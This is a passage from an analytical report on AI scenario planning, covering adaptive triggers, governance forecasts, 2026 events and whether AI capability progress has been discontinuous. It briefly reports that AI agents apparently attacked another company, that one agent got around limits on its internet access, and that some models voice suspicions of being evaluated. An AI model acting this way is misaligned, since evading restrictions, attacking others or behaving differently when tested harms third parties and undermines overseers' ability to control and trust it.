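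The choice of scenarios also determines much of the resulting list of capabilities. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list were about terrorism, and the list reflected that focus. Mengesha and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing their questions in advance, but where several scenarios fitted the same combination, they took the most severe one. They report that every scenario in the library fits at least two of the five British futures, though most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that expects slow progress would therefore get a list designed largely for faster progress.

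### Acting on a trigger in time

Some capabilities are too expensive to maintain for a crisis that may never come. An adaptive plan delays spending until a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger, and specifies in advance what happens then. Dutch flood planners use such plans and might raise a dike only after the sea has risen by a certain amount. The safety frameworks of AI companies follow the same idea. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method has no triggers, so a government can use it to decide which capabilities to maintain but not when to start paying for them.

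Adding an adaptive plan to the loss table shows its appeal and its weakness. Suppose the government starts with light rules, spends 2 on monitoring, and switches to strict rules if it sees fast progress.

| | Light rules | Strict rules | Adaptive, trigger works | Adaptive, trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 10 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Fast progress | 90 | 50 | 55 | 92 |

If the trigger works, the adaptive plan's greatest regret is 5, half that of strict rules. If it fails, the regret under fast progress is 42, worse than light rules with no plan. With a 30% chance of fast progress, the adaptive plan beats strict rules on average if the trigger fails less than about 37% of the time. With a 50% chance, the trigger must fail less than about 8% of the time.

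A trigger has to come early enough for the response to take effect. If the task horizon doubles every *D* months and a response takes *L* months, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response is ready. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place when AI can do month-long tasks, or 167 hours of work, and needs a year to prepare them. With a four-month doubling time, it must start when the task horizon is about 21 hours. With the slow doubling time of 207 days, it can wait until the horizon is about 49 hours. A law that takes three years would, with the four-month doubling time, need a trigger of about 20 minutes, which AI systems passed long ago.

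Uncertain measurements make this harder. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that an official with a trigger set at 21 hours could not have said whether the model had crossed it. The crossing of Anthropic's threshold for faster research was just as hard to date. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where countries can fail to act together because they disagree about where a dangerous threshold lies.

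Even after an undisputed trigger, action may come late or not at all. By the time AI has displaced enough workers to set off the fiscal measures in Sytsma's report, many of them will already have gone without income for months. Companies may also hesitate because of competitors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify.

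Attaching early triggers to cheap, reversible steps seems sensible. A 21-hour task horizon might prompt a government to draft emergency powers and hire specialists, but it would wait for stronger evidence before restricting companies. A false alarm would waste some staff time, and a late alarm would do less damage because the government would already have done part of the preparation.

### Whether governance can be forecast

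Some governance responses are laws with set effective dates. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to be open about safety, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. A scenario writer can treat such laws much as Wack treated his predetermined elements, although legislatures can still amend them.

Decisions that depend on a few leaders are much harder to forecast, because there have been few comparable cases and leaders may change course in response to a forecast. Forecasters can still build a track record on questions with clear answers, such as whether two countries will sign an agreement by a given date. The broader quality of governance is harder to score.

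The Council on Foreign Relations survey asked respondents to rate how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant that each major country would have its own competing system, and 100 meant that all of them would follow common, enforced rules. Brandt and Segal received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, though only 237 people answered every section. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the median was 29.

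The survey's respondents were much more divided about capability. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the leading models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens, and few chose the middle. Fragmented rules could therefore occur whether few or many actors can build these models, so a scenario writer using the survey would need at least two scenarios with weak governance.

More than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Only the claim about an accident is a real prediction, because a binding treaty would make governance more coherent almost by definition. A little over half expected a conflict between the United States and China to fragment governance, and the largest group thought an agreement between those two countries would most likely lead to a wider binding one.

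The median of 29 is a score, not a probability, and nobody has defined what a score of 29 would look like in 2035, so nobody will be able to tell whether the respondents were right. The respondents came from the networks of the council and its partner institutes. About 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. More called themselves familiar with international relations (73%) than with the technical side of AI (39%). The survey is useful as a record of what the foreign policy establishment expected in mid-2026, just before several events that bear on the question.

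### Published scenarios and the events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. It then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September an agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider training pause that covered its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

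Governments acted in the same month. On September 25 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

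The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain gives up its misaligned model despite the race with China, matches the pauses most closely. In "The Corked Bottle," one of eight AGI scenarios that RAND published in 2025, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction, according to a summary by geopolitic.ro (2025). In both scenarios, alarming behavior by AI systems leads developers to stop, as it did at OpenAI. But OpenAI acted alone and, at least in August, for only a few weeks, so its pauses were far smaller than the halt in "The Corked Bottle."

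The White House accord fits Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch path, in which companies keep control and governments intervene only mildly. Barnett and Scher list, as a research question, which mild measures could reduce racing between American companies. Their expectation that governments would become more involved looks right so far. However, it is too early to tell whether light regulation is untenable, as they claim, because a voluntary accord could either lead to binding rules or take their place. None of the scenarios described here branches on a voluntary accord, perhaps because an accord is less dramatic than a government takeover.

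The 2026 dialogue might lead to the kind of deal that *AI 2040* places in 2029, though discussing incidents is a much smaller step than letting a rival check compliance. The multilateral safety agreement that the Centre for Future Generations uses as a driver would be a larger step still. Neither of Anthropic's 2028 scenarios contains such an agreement. The company expected talks to go best with a large American lead, and it is not yet known what they will produce with the present one.

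This sequence slightly supports the view of Brandt and Segal's respondents, because an incident did precede moves toward cooperation involving the two countries they considered most important. But the United States and China may have had other reasons to talk, and neither the accord nor the dialogue meets the survey's standard for coherent governance, because neither creates common rules that anyone enforces.

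Published scenarios therefore anticipated the kinds of governance response better than their scale. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the scenarios covered almost everything from no regulation to a worldwide halt, and one of them was likely to resemble whatever happened. Writing down questions now about how these responses will develop would be a harder test. By the end of 2027, will an outside auditor have publicly reported that a company broke the White House accord? Will the United States and China have agreed to let inspectors into any data center? Will two competing companies have paused training at the same time under a shared rule? At least one answer would have to be yes in a scenario where voluntary measures grow into binding ones, but all three could be no if voluntary measures replace binding ones.

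## What counts as discontinuous progress and whether AI has shown it

A sudden jump in AI capability could overtake an accord or a treaty before anyone could judge whether it was working. People use "sudden" to mean four different things, and how seriously to take this possibility depends on which one they mean.

A jump above trend happens once. Suppose a test score has been rising five points a year and a new model adds 20 points in a month. The score is now nearly four years ahead of the trend, and it may then go back to rising five points a year. If the trend gets faster instead, the score starts rising ten points a year without a jump, and after four years it is also 20 points above the old trend.

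A threshold effect occurs when an ability improves smoothly but its usefulness jumps. A court can't rely on a translation program that gets one sentence in ten wrong, but it might dismiss its interpreters once the error rate falls to one in 10,000, even if each version of the program was only slightly better than the last.

The public may also learn all at once about progress that happened gradually in private. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that selected partners had been using Claude Fable 5.2 for some time before Anthropic released it. On the day of the release, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a new mathematical proof obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model. Anyone who measures progress by public releases will date such advances too late and may mistake months of steady work for a sudden leap.

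Only a jump above trend is a discontinuity.

### Measuring a jump in years

The usual measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical study that the research group last updated in 2020. It extends the earlier trend to the date of the new record and divides the excess by the earlier annual rate:

discontinuity in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / previous annual rate

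In the study's example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. That trend would have reached 610 units by now, but a new development reaches 800. The extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so this is a discontinuity of 95 years.

Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues applied this to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. The researchers counted 88 jumps of at least ten years in all, but in only 20 cases did they think the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out an ordinary continuation. Fourteen of those 20 exceeded a century, and ten events caused them. (A summary by Grace (2020) counts 37 trends, and adds five events that caused clear jumps of between ten and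 100 years.)

Some of the jumps were very large. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead in operating temperature. After that discovery, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, up from 0.41, so one discovery can produce both a jump and a faster trend.

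The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so these counts can't be used as the odds of a jump in AI, and AI Impacts treats the frequencies as a loose upper bound.

The result also depends on what the researchers measured. For example, nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in only two of the six that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The result depends on the assumed shape of the trend as well. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has 11 jumps relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a hyperbolic curve.

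Two of the trends concerned AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet is often described as the start of the current era of AI, so its absence from the list of such jumps is surprising, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

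### Doublings of world output

A different definition concerns the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are generally vague, and quotes a more exact proposal from AI researcher Paul Christiano, based on economic output. Under his proposal, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two.

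"Slow" is relative here. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while one that grows 3% a year needs 23 years to double. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 100. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that, AI output was only about 1. In the four years before the doubling year, the economy grew by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. That growth falls just short of doubling the economy, so this takeoff is on the border of "slow", yet a finance ministry would have noticed little until two years before output doubled in a single year.

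The definition also measures AI's effect on the economy, which can differ from its capabilities. If laws or distrust keep companies from using capable systems, output will lag behind what those systems could produce. And some people who expect an abrupt takeoff think AI could seize control while growth was still normal, in which case neither doubling would come in time to serve as a warning. A measure of capability is more useful for comparing AI models.

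### The jump in September 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one scale without a maximum. In the table that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 analysis, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the best model in mid-September 2024 should have scored about 130.7. That month OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It scored 135.8, or 5.1 points above the trend, which is a jump of 1.7 years. (An earlier edition of the index put GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9. The earlier rate is then 3.3 points a year and the jump 1.6 years.)

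This figure depends heavily on the choice of trend, as three other baselines show. The first is Epoch AI's estimate of about eight points a year before April 2024, using data back to December 2021. The second is the line Epoch AI fitted to all the leading non-reasoning models, including some released after o1-preview. The third uses only the four months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected score, September 2024 | Excess of o1-preview | Jump |
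|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 years |
| Estimate for before April 2024 | 8 | 131.8 | 3.9 | 6 months |
| Line through non-reasoning models | 6 | 132.6 | 3.2 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 132.6 | 3.1 | 3 months |

The longest jump comes from a baseline that includes nearly a year in which the frontier hardly moved. The score for o1-preview is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 132.2 to 139.3. With the first baseline, that range gives a jump of six months to almost three years. Reasoning models seem to have brought a real jump, probably of more than a few months and less than two years.

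Nothing in the table comes near the ten-year jump that AI Impacts required. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, but GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 40 points apart. The ten-year standard works better for the history of shipbuilding than for AI, and in a four-year scenario even a one-year jump is large.

### A faster trend since then

The faster rate of improvement has since mattered more than the initial jump. When Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points higher in September 2024, then rises 14 points a year instead of six. By September 2026, the faster rate had added about 16 points, more than three times the initial jump.

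Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well they predicted later results, mainly those from the following six months. The four series were the capabilities index, METR's task horizon, a math index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For the first three, the best predictor was two separate lines, with the line for reasoning models starting with a one-time jump and rising two to three times as fast. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up.

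WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models for those conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect. But Epoch AI concedes that the other three measures lean toward programming and math, where a computer can check the answers and training works especially well. Progress in fields such as law or management, where answers are harder to score, may not have accelerated as much.

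### GPT-6 Astra on the index

The same calculation gives almost no jump for September 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the previous record in Epoch AI's table, 162.5, on June 9. At 15 points a year, the frontier should have reached 166.0 by September 3, when OpenAI began to release Astra. Epoch AI has published two scores for Astra, 167 and 166, the second of which appears in Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was therefore at most one point above the trend, which is less than a month of progress.

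Even that point may not be real, because two editions of the index can differ by about as much as the supposed jump. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 in Epoch AI's September table and 162 in Lee's. Progress had also been slow over the summer. No model in the table released between Fable 5 and mid-August beat Fable 5's score, while the trend line had risen to 164.5, and Astra largely made up the shortfall against that trend. Both of Astra's scores are well inside the range of 162.0 to 170.8 that Epoch AI predicted for a new leading model on that date.

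### Why single test scores leap

Some individual tests give a different impression. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and in September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7%.

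Astra improved much less elsewhere. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another composite index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra gained 6 points over Sol, only enough to tie with Claude Fable 5.1.

Part of the explanation is that a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. The math index in Epoch AI's report uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

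*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose every question on a test has the same difficulty and *a* is 1. If ability rises in equal steps of two, the score changes like this:

| Ability minus difficulty | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
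| Expected score | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |

The first step adds four percentage points and the third adds 46, although ability improves by the same amount each time. A test with a wider range of difficulty would produce a gentler curve. But test designers want problems that current models can't solve, so scores on new tests tend to start at the flat bottom of the curve.

Converting a score to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), undoes the distortion if the formula holds. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month between March and July. Extending that line to September gives 40%, so Astra's 62.7% looks three months ahead of the trend. In log-odds, the scores rose by about 1.1 a month over the same period, and extending that line gives 66%, slightly more than Astra achieved. Two earlier points make a very weak trend, but they show that the apparent jump depends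 on the scale. Neither calculation can show whether the rise from 0.50% to 30.2% was discontinuous, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates leaps further. In a hypothetical puzzle that requires 50 correct moves in a row, a model that gets each move right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of finishing (0.9⁵⁰). If its error rate halves every two months, that chance rises to 53% after six months.

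The way a test is run can matter as much as the model. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another on the same day. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. The model was the same in both runs, so its training can't explain the 37-point difference.

A chart of a single company's models can also show a leap that the field did not make. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's score on the hardest tier of a difficult math test rose from under 10% with Opus 4.5 to 88% with Fable 5 in little more than six months. But much of that rise was catching up, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released seven weeks before Fable 5, had already reached about 75%.

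### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. Arithmetic was a standard example because scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

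Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produced most of these leaps. If a model gets credit only for an exactly correct sum, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. When the researchers gave partial credit for each correct digit, the same models improved smoothly.

Later work suggests that scoring only partly explains sudden jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the probability of learning it changed gradually with model size. A developer who trains one large model sees only one of these outcomes, so the result can be a surprise even when the probability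 changes smoothly.

The word "mirage" also goes too far for people who use the system. An accountant needs the exact sum and can't use one with only some of the digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the underlying ability was more predictable than it looked, but it may still be hard to predict when that ability becomes useful, because that depends on how much accuracy the task requires.

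### How automated research could cause a break

The most serious argument for a future discontinuity is that AI systems will take over AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator of rapid gains and potential discontinuities is how much AI speeds up this research.

In a simple model, steady automation could lead to an abrupt change in the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share *s* of research work almost instantly, and people do the rest at the same pace as before. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 0% to 50% adds less speed than going from 90% to 92%, which raises it from 10 to 12.5 times the original. If this model is right, past trends are a poor guide to the last stage of automation.

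However, faster thinking doesn't speed up the chips that researchers need to run experiments. If experiments take up half the time and AI can't shorten them, research can't go more than twice as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. AI might compensate by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. People who expect a break generally think AI will find such ways around the shortage of chips, while skeptics think the shortage will outweigh these gains. Progress could also slow if each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

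Even a large acceleration would appear first as a faster trend. If research goes *m* times as fast and a new model comes out after *t* years, it will be (*m* − 1) × *t* years ahead of the old trend. At double speed with a release every three months, each new model adds three months to the gap. A one-year jump between quarterly releases would require research to go five times as fast. But the public would also see a one-year jump if a company kept its models secret for a year while working at double speed, then released one.

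Tom Davidson's model, which includes this feedback, has no single break of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do 100%, and less than one more year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Progress along such a path could be continuous and still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

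### The evidence so far

The best evidence that this process has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In the simple model above, a doubling means that AI has automated half of all research work, which is about where Sarma and colleagues set their trigger for reassessment. The low end of METR's range means that AI has automated less than a quarter of that work.

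Public models show no break yet. Astra fits the trend on the capabilities index, and its gains are uneven and do not favor AI research. Lee reports that it set a record of 170 on the math version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Most AI research involves writing and running software, so a model that had transformed research would be expected to stand out there. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

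This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a break in the trend could take months to become visible. Suppose the pace of the frontier doubled to 28 points a year at the start of October 2026. The best model would score about 173.5 on January 1, 2027, instead of the 170 on Epoch AI's trend line. That is still inside the 90% prediction interval for that date (166.2 to 176.4). If the interval keeps widening at the same rate, the best score would not rise above it until about April. Models also take time to build and release, so those released in September mostly reflect research from before the period METR examined.

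Tests may become less informative in the meantime. According to Denar.mk, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voice suspicions of being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models, which makes it harder to infer how they would behave in real use. Companies could detect an acceleration earlier from their own records of how much research AI does. Sarma and colleagues want companies to keep these records in a standard format, but warn that a company may be reluctant to share its records if competitors don't share theirs, or if it fears that regulators will react.

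## Whether discontinuity defeats paired scenarios

A jump in AI capability could leave a planner with a careful comparison of two futures that can no longer happen. The argument that this defeats paired scenarios has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A planner can learn from the difference between two scenarios only if the background they share is sound.
2. Two scenarios with a fixed end date assume some range of AI capability at that date.
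3. A jump can put capability outside that range.
4. Both scenarios then fail together, because they made the same assumption.
5. The planner therefore learns nothing from the difference between them.

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that a pair of scenarios would fail after a jump. To conclude that the pair is useless before then, a critic must also show that a jump is likely enough to matter. The premises themselves have weaknesses too.

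### How sound the background has to be

Many errors in the assumptions two scenarios share don't affect the choice between policies. Suppose two scenarios for 2030 compare a strict and a weak rule for reporting AI accidents, and both assume AI systems that can finish month-long projects. If the systems can finish year-long projects instead, there will probably be more accidents than either scenario describes. But companies will still hide more of them under the weak rule, so the comparison still leads to the right choice. An error about capabilities matters more when the scenarios compare retraining programs, because the best program depends on which jobs AI can do.

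More generally, let *L*(policy, *c*) be the loss under a policy when AI has capability *c*. A pair shows the difference *L*(light, *c*) − *L*(strict, *c*) at the capability its writers assumed, but an official needs the difference at the capability that arrives. Even if errors in the background make every loss in the pair wrong, the official will still choose the better policy as long as the difference has the same sign at both levels.

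### How wide a range the writers assume

A fixed end date involves an assumption about capability, but writers decide how wide a range to cover. The OECD's four trajectories for 2030 range from a stall to AI that surpasses people at cognitive work, so only an extraordinary jump would take AI outside them. A pair usually covers a much narrower range, which is a drawback of holding capability fixed to isolate the effect of something else.

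The effect of a discontinuity also depends on how much progress the pair already assumes. Anthropic's two scenarios assume transformative AI by 2028, so a jump in 2027 would make it arrive earlier without contradicting their background. The same jump would undermine a pair that assumed modest progress until 2030 much more.

Scenario writers can measure the width of their range in years of progress, the unit researchers use for jumps. The top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for January 1, 2027, is 6.4 points above its trend line, or about five and a half months of progress at the current rate, so a one-year jump would fall outside the interval. But a pair of scenarios for 2030 that allowed for AI two years ahead of the trend would have room for a jump like the one in September 2024, which was probably smaller than two years.

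A jump also takes time to have consequences. If it came two months before the end date, the AI systems would be outside the range the scenarios cover, but laws, jobs and alliances would still be much as the scenarios described them.

### Whether both scenarios fail together

The same jump can invalidate more of one scenario than the other. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that needs far fewer chips. This could erase the large American lead in Anthropic's first scenario, because that lead depends on computing power. It would change less in the second, where China is already close behind. This would show a planner that the benefit of chip controls depends on how much computing power the best methods need.

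The policy can also affect whether a jump happens. For example, the agreement in *AI 2040* makes AI research public, which would make it hard for a single company to pull far ahead in secret. Without the agreement, one might succeed. A jump might then occur only in the scenario without the agreement, and the policy would have caused the difference.

Both scenarios fail in the same way mainly when their policies are unrelated to the jump in capabilities, for example if the pair is about automation taxes and the jump comes from an unexpected discovery in a university laboratory.

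### What scenario studies do with discontinuity

Many scenario writers make no allowance for a discontinuity. In 2005 Philip van Notten and colleagues published a comparison of 22 scenario studies, which the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarizes. They counted political and social shocks as discontinuities, as well as jumps above a trend. Eleven of the 22 studies included none. Of the other 11, seven aimed to raise awareness of possible futures and four aimed to show readers where they could influence events. Ten of those 11 relied mainly on group discussion and qualitative judgment instead of a formal procedure, and no study based on a computer model included a discontinuity.

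The sample suggests that studies built on models are the least likely to contain a discontinuity. This is a problem for the strictest kind of pair, in which climate researchers run one model with and without a policy. But the sample has only 22 studies, and these numbers reflect what writers chose to do. The method does allow a discontinuity, since 11 studies contain one.

In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), van Notten concludes that scenarios do not automatically address discontinuity. He recommends that organizations develop a "culture of curiosity" about the future instead of just commissioning a study.

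In 1999 a US commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman found a similar pattern in national security. The 20 scenario studies it reviewed, 11 of which used Shell's method or a variant of it, tended to extend current concerns and rarely included anything startling. Yet before September 11, 2001, the commission's own main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, so planners could have imagined them.

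Foresight researchers disagree about the cause. Postma and Liebl (2005) blame the method itself, arguing that the usual approach removes surprising or paradoxical developments because these look inconsistent. The invented three-driver matrix lost the combination of fast progress and open access this way.

Postma and Liebl suggest building scenarios from trends instead of two main drivers, and including developments that seem contradictory to test whether they really contradict each other. They also suggest choosing an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about. The agency's review agrees that scenarios built from trends accommodate surprises more easily, but notes that people often consider this approach too time-consuming.

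*Global Discontinuity* (2023), a review of global environmental scenarios, puts more of the blame on the people and institutions that produce the scenarios. It describes a "continuity bias" with four causes: a belief that change is gradual, scientists' reluctance to speculate, the need for government approval, and the convenience of models fitted to past data. For example, an influential set of emissions scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. The review's proposed remedies include recruiting scenario writers from more disciplines, developing new quantitative methods, and perhaps adopting a code of professional ethics to counter the reluctance to speculate.

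A third explanation is that planners lack a procedure for finding breaks. Burt (2007), in *Why are we surprised at surprises?*, notes that the scenario literature has little discussion of how to identify the conditions that could produce a break, and adds system analysis and a theory of disruption to the usual method to help identify them. For AI, such an analysis would probably start with automated research.

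AI scenario writers seem less prone to this bias than environmental ones. *AI 2027*, the OECD paper and the sets from the British government and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) all include very rapid progress. But most describe a trend that speeds up, which gives officials at least some warning. Sudden jumps with no earlier acceleration are much rarer.

### The chance of a jump before the end date

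How much this matters depends partly on how long the scenarios run. If the chance of a jump is *r* in every year, regardless of what happened before, the chance of no jump in *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table assumes that the chance is 10% a year and that the pairs start in late 2026. The last column gives the average share of the period that comes after the first jump, counting a period with no jump as zero.

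| End of the pair | Length | Chance of no jump | Average share of the period after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 81% | 10% |
| 2030 | 4 years | 66% | 18% |
| 2040 | 14 years | 23% | 48% |

On this assumption, a jump is likely by 2040 but unlikely by 2028. The chance of one during the four years covered by the 2030 pair is about one in three, but on average, counting cases with no jump, less than a fifth of that period would come after a jump.

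The 10% is only an assumption, because nobody has a good base rate for jumps in AI. AI Impacts' count of historical jumps gives only a loose upper bound. Epoch AI's index contains one fairly clear jump in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, but one event is weak evidence of how often jumps happen. If the yearly chance were 3%, there would be about a one in ten chance of at least one jump in that time, and if it were 50%, there would be about a three in ten chance of no more than one. Van Notten also warns against treating recent shocks as evidence that shocks have become more frequent.

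The figure also depends on the size of the jump. Jumps of six months may be fairly common, but a pair with a reasonable range could still cover one. A jump of five years would defeat nearly any pair for 2030, though nothing like it appears in the AI record so far. The yearly chance could also rise as AI systems take over more of AI research.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a jump matters most for long scenarios. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that jumps never happen and that they have a 20% chance each year. The average is still 10%, and the chance of no jump is 82% over two years and 70% over four, close to the figures in the table. Over fourteen years, however, it is 52% instead of 23%. An analyst who is unsure whether jumps can happen at all should therefore be less pessimistic about a 2040 pair than the table suggests.

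### How a jump changes the choice of policy

A jump that ruins the description of 2030 may still leave the choice of policy unchanged. To see when it does, we can add a jump to the loss table from the section on pairs. Suppose it causes a loss of 100 under light rules and 160 under strict ones:

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 10 | 20 |
| Fast progress | 90 | 50 |
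| Jump | 100 | 160 |

Strict domestic rules could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more harmful if it happened abroad. A foreign military might use the new systems immediately, while hospitals and power companies at home waited months for permission to defend themselves with comparable systems.

If there is no jump and slow and fast progress are equally likely, light rules cause an average loss of 50 and strict rules 35, so strict rules are better by 15. With a jump, they are worse by 60. If *q* is the chance of a jump, strict rules are better on average only when 15(1 − *q*) is greater than 60*q*, which means *q* is below 20%.

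With a 10% yearly chance, *q* is 19% for a pair that ends in 2028 and 34% for one that ends in 2030. An official using the same losses would narrowly favor strict rules for the first period and choose light rules for the second. The ranking reverses at a yearly chance of about 10.6% over two years, 5.4% over four and 1.6% over fourteen, so even a small yearly risk could change a long-term policy.

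If the jump instead causes the same loss under both policies, the ranking never reverses, because strict rules are better by 15 without a jump and no worse with one. If *q* is 34%, their average advantage falls from 15 to about 10, but an official who had never considered a jump would still have chosen correctly.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who judged possible outcomes by how surprising they would be and paid special attention to extreme ones. An official who finds a jump plausible could include it without estimating its chance, and then apply minimax regret. In the new table, the greatest regret is 40 for light rules (if progress is fast) and 60 for strict rules (if there is a jump). Adding the jump therefore changes the choice from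 strict rules to light ones, however unlikely the jump is.

The original ranking can also return if the policy affects the chance of a jump. Suppose strict rules halve the yearly chance from 10% to 5%, perhaps because they limit automated research. Over four years, the chance of a jump is 34% under light rules and about 19% under strict ones. The average loss is 67 under light rules and 58 under strict ones, so strict rules are better again, even though a jump would still cause more harm under them.

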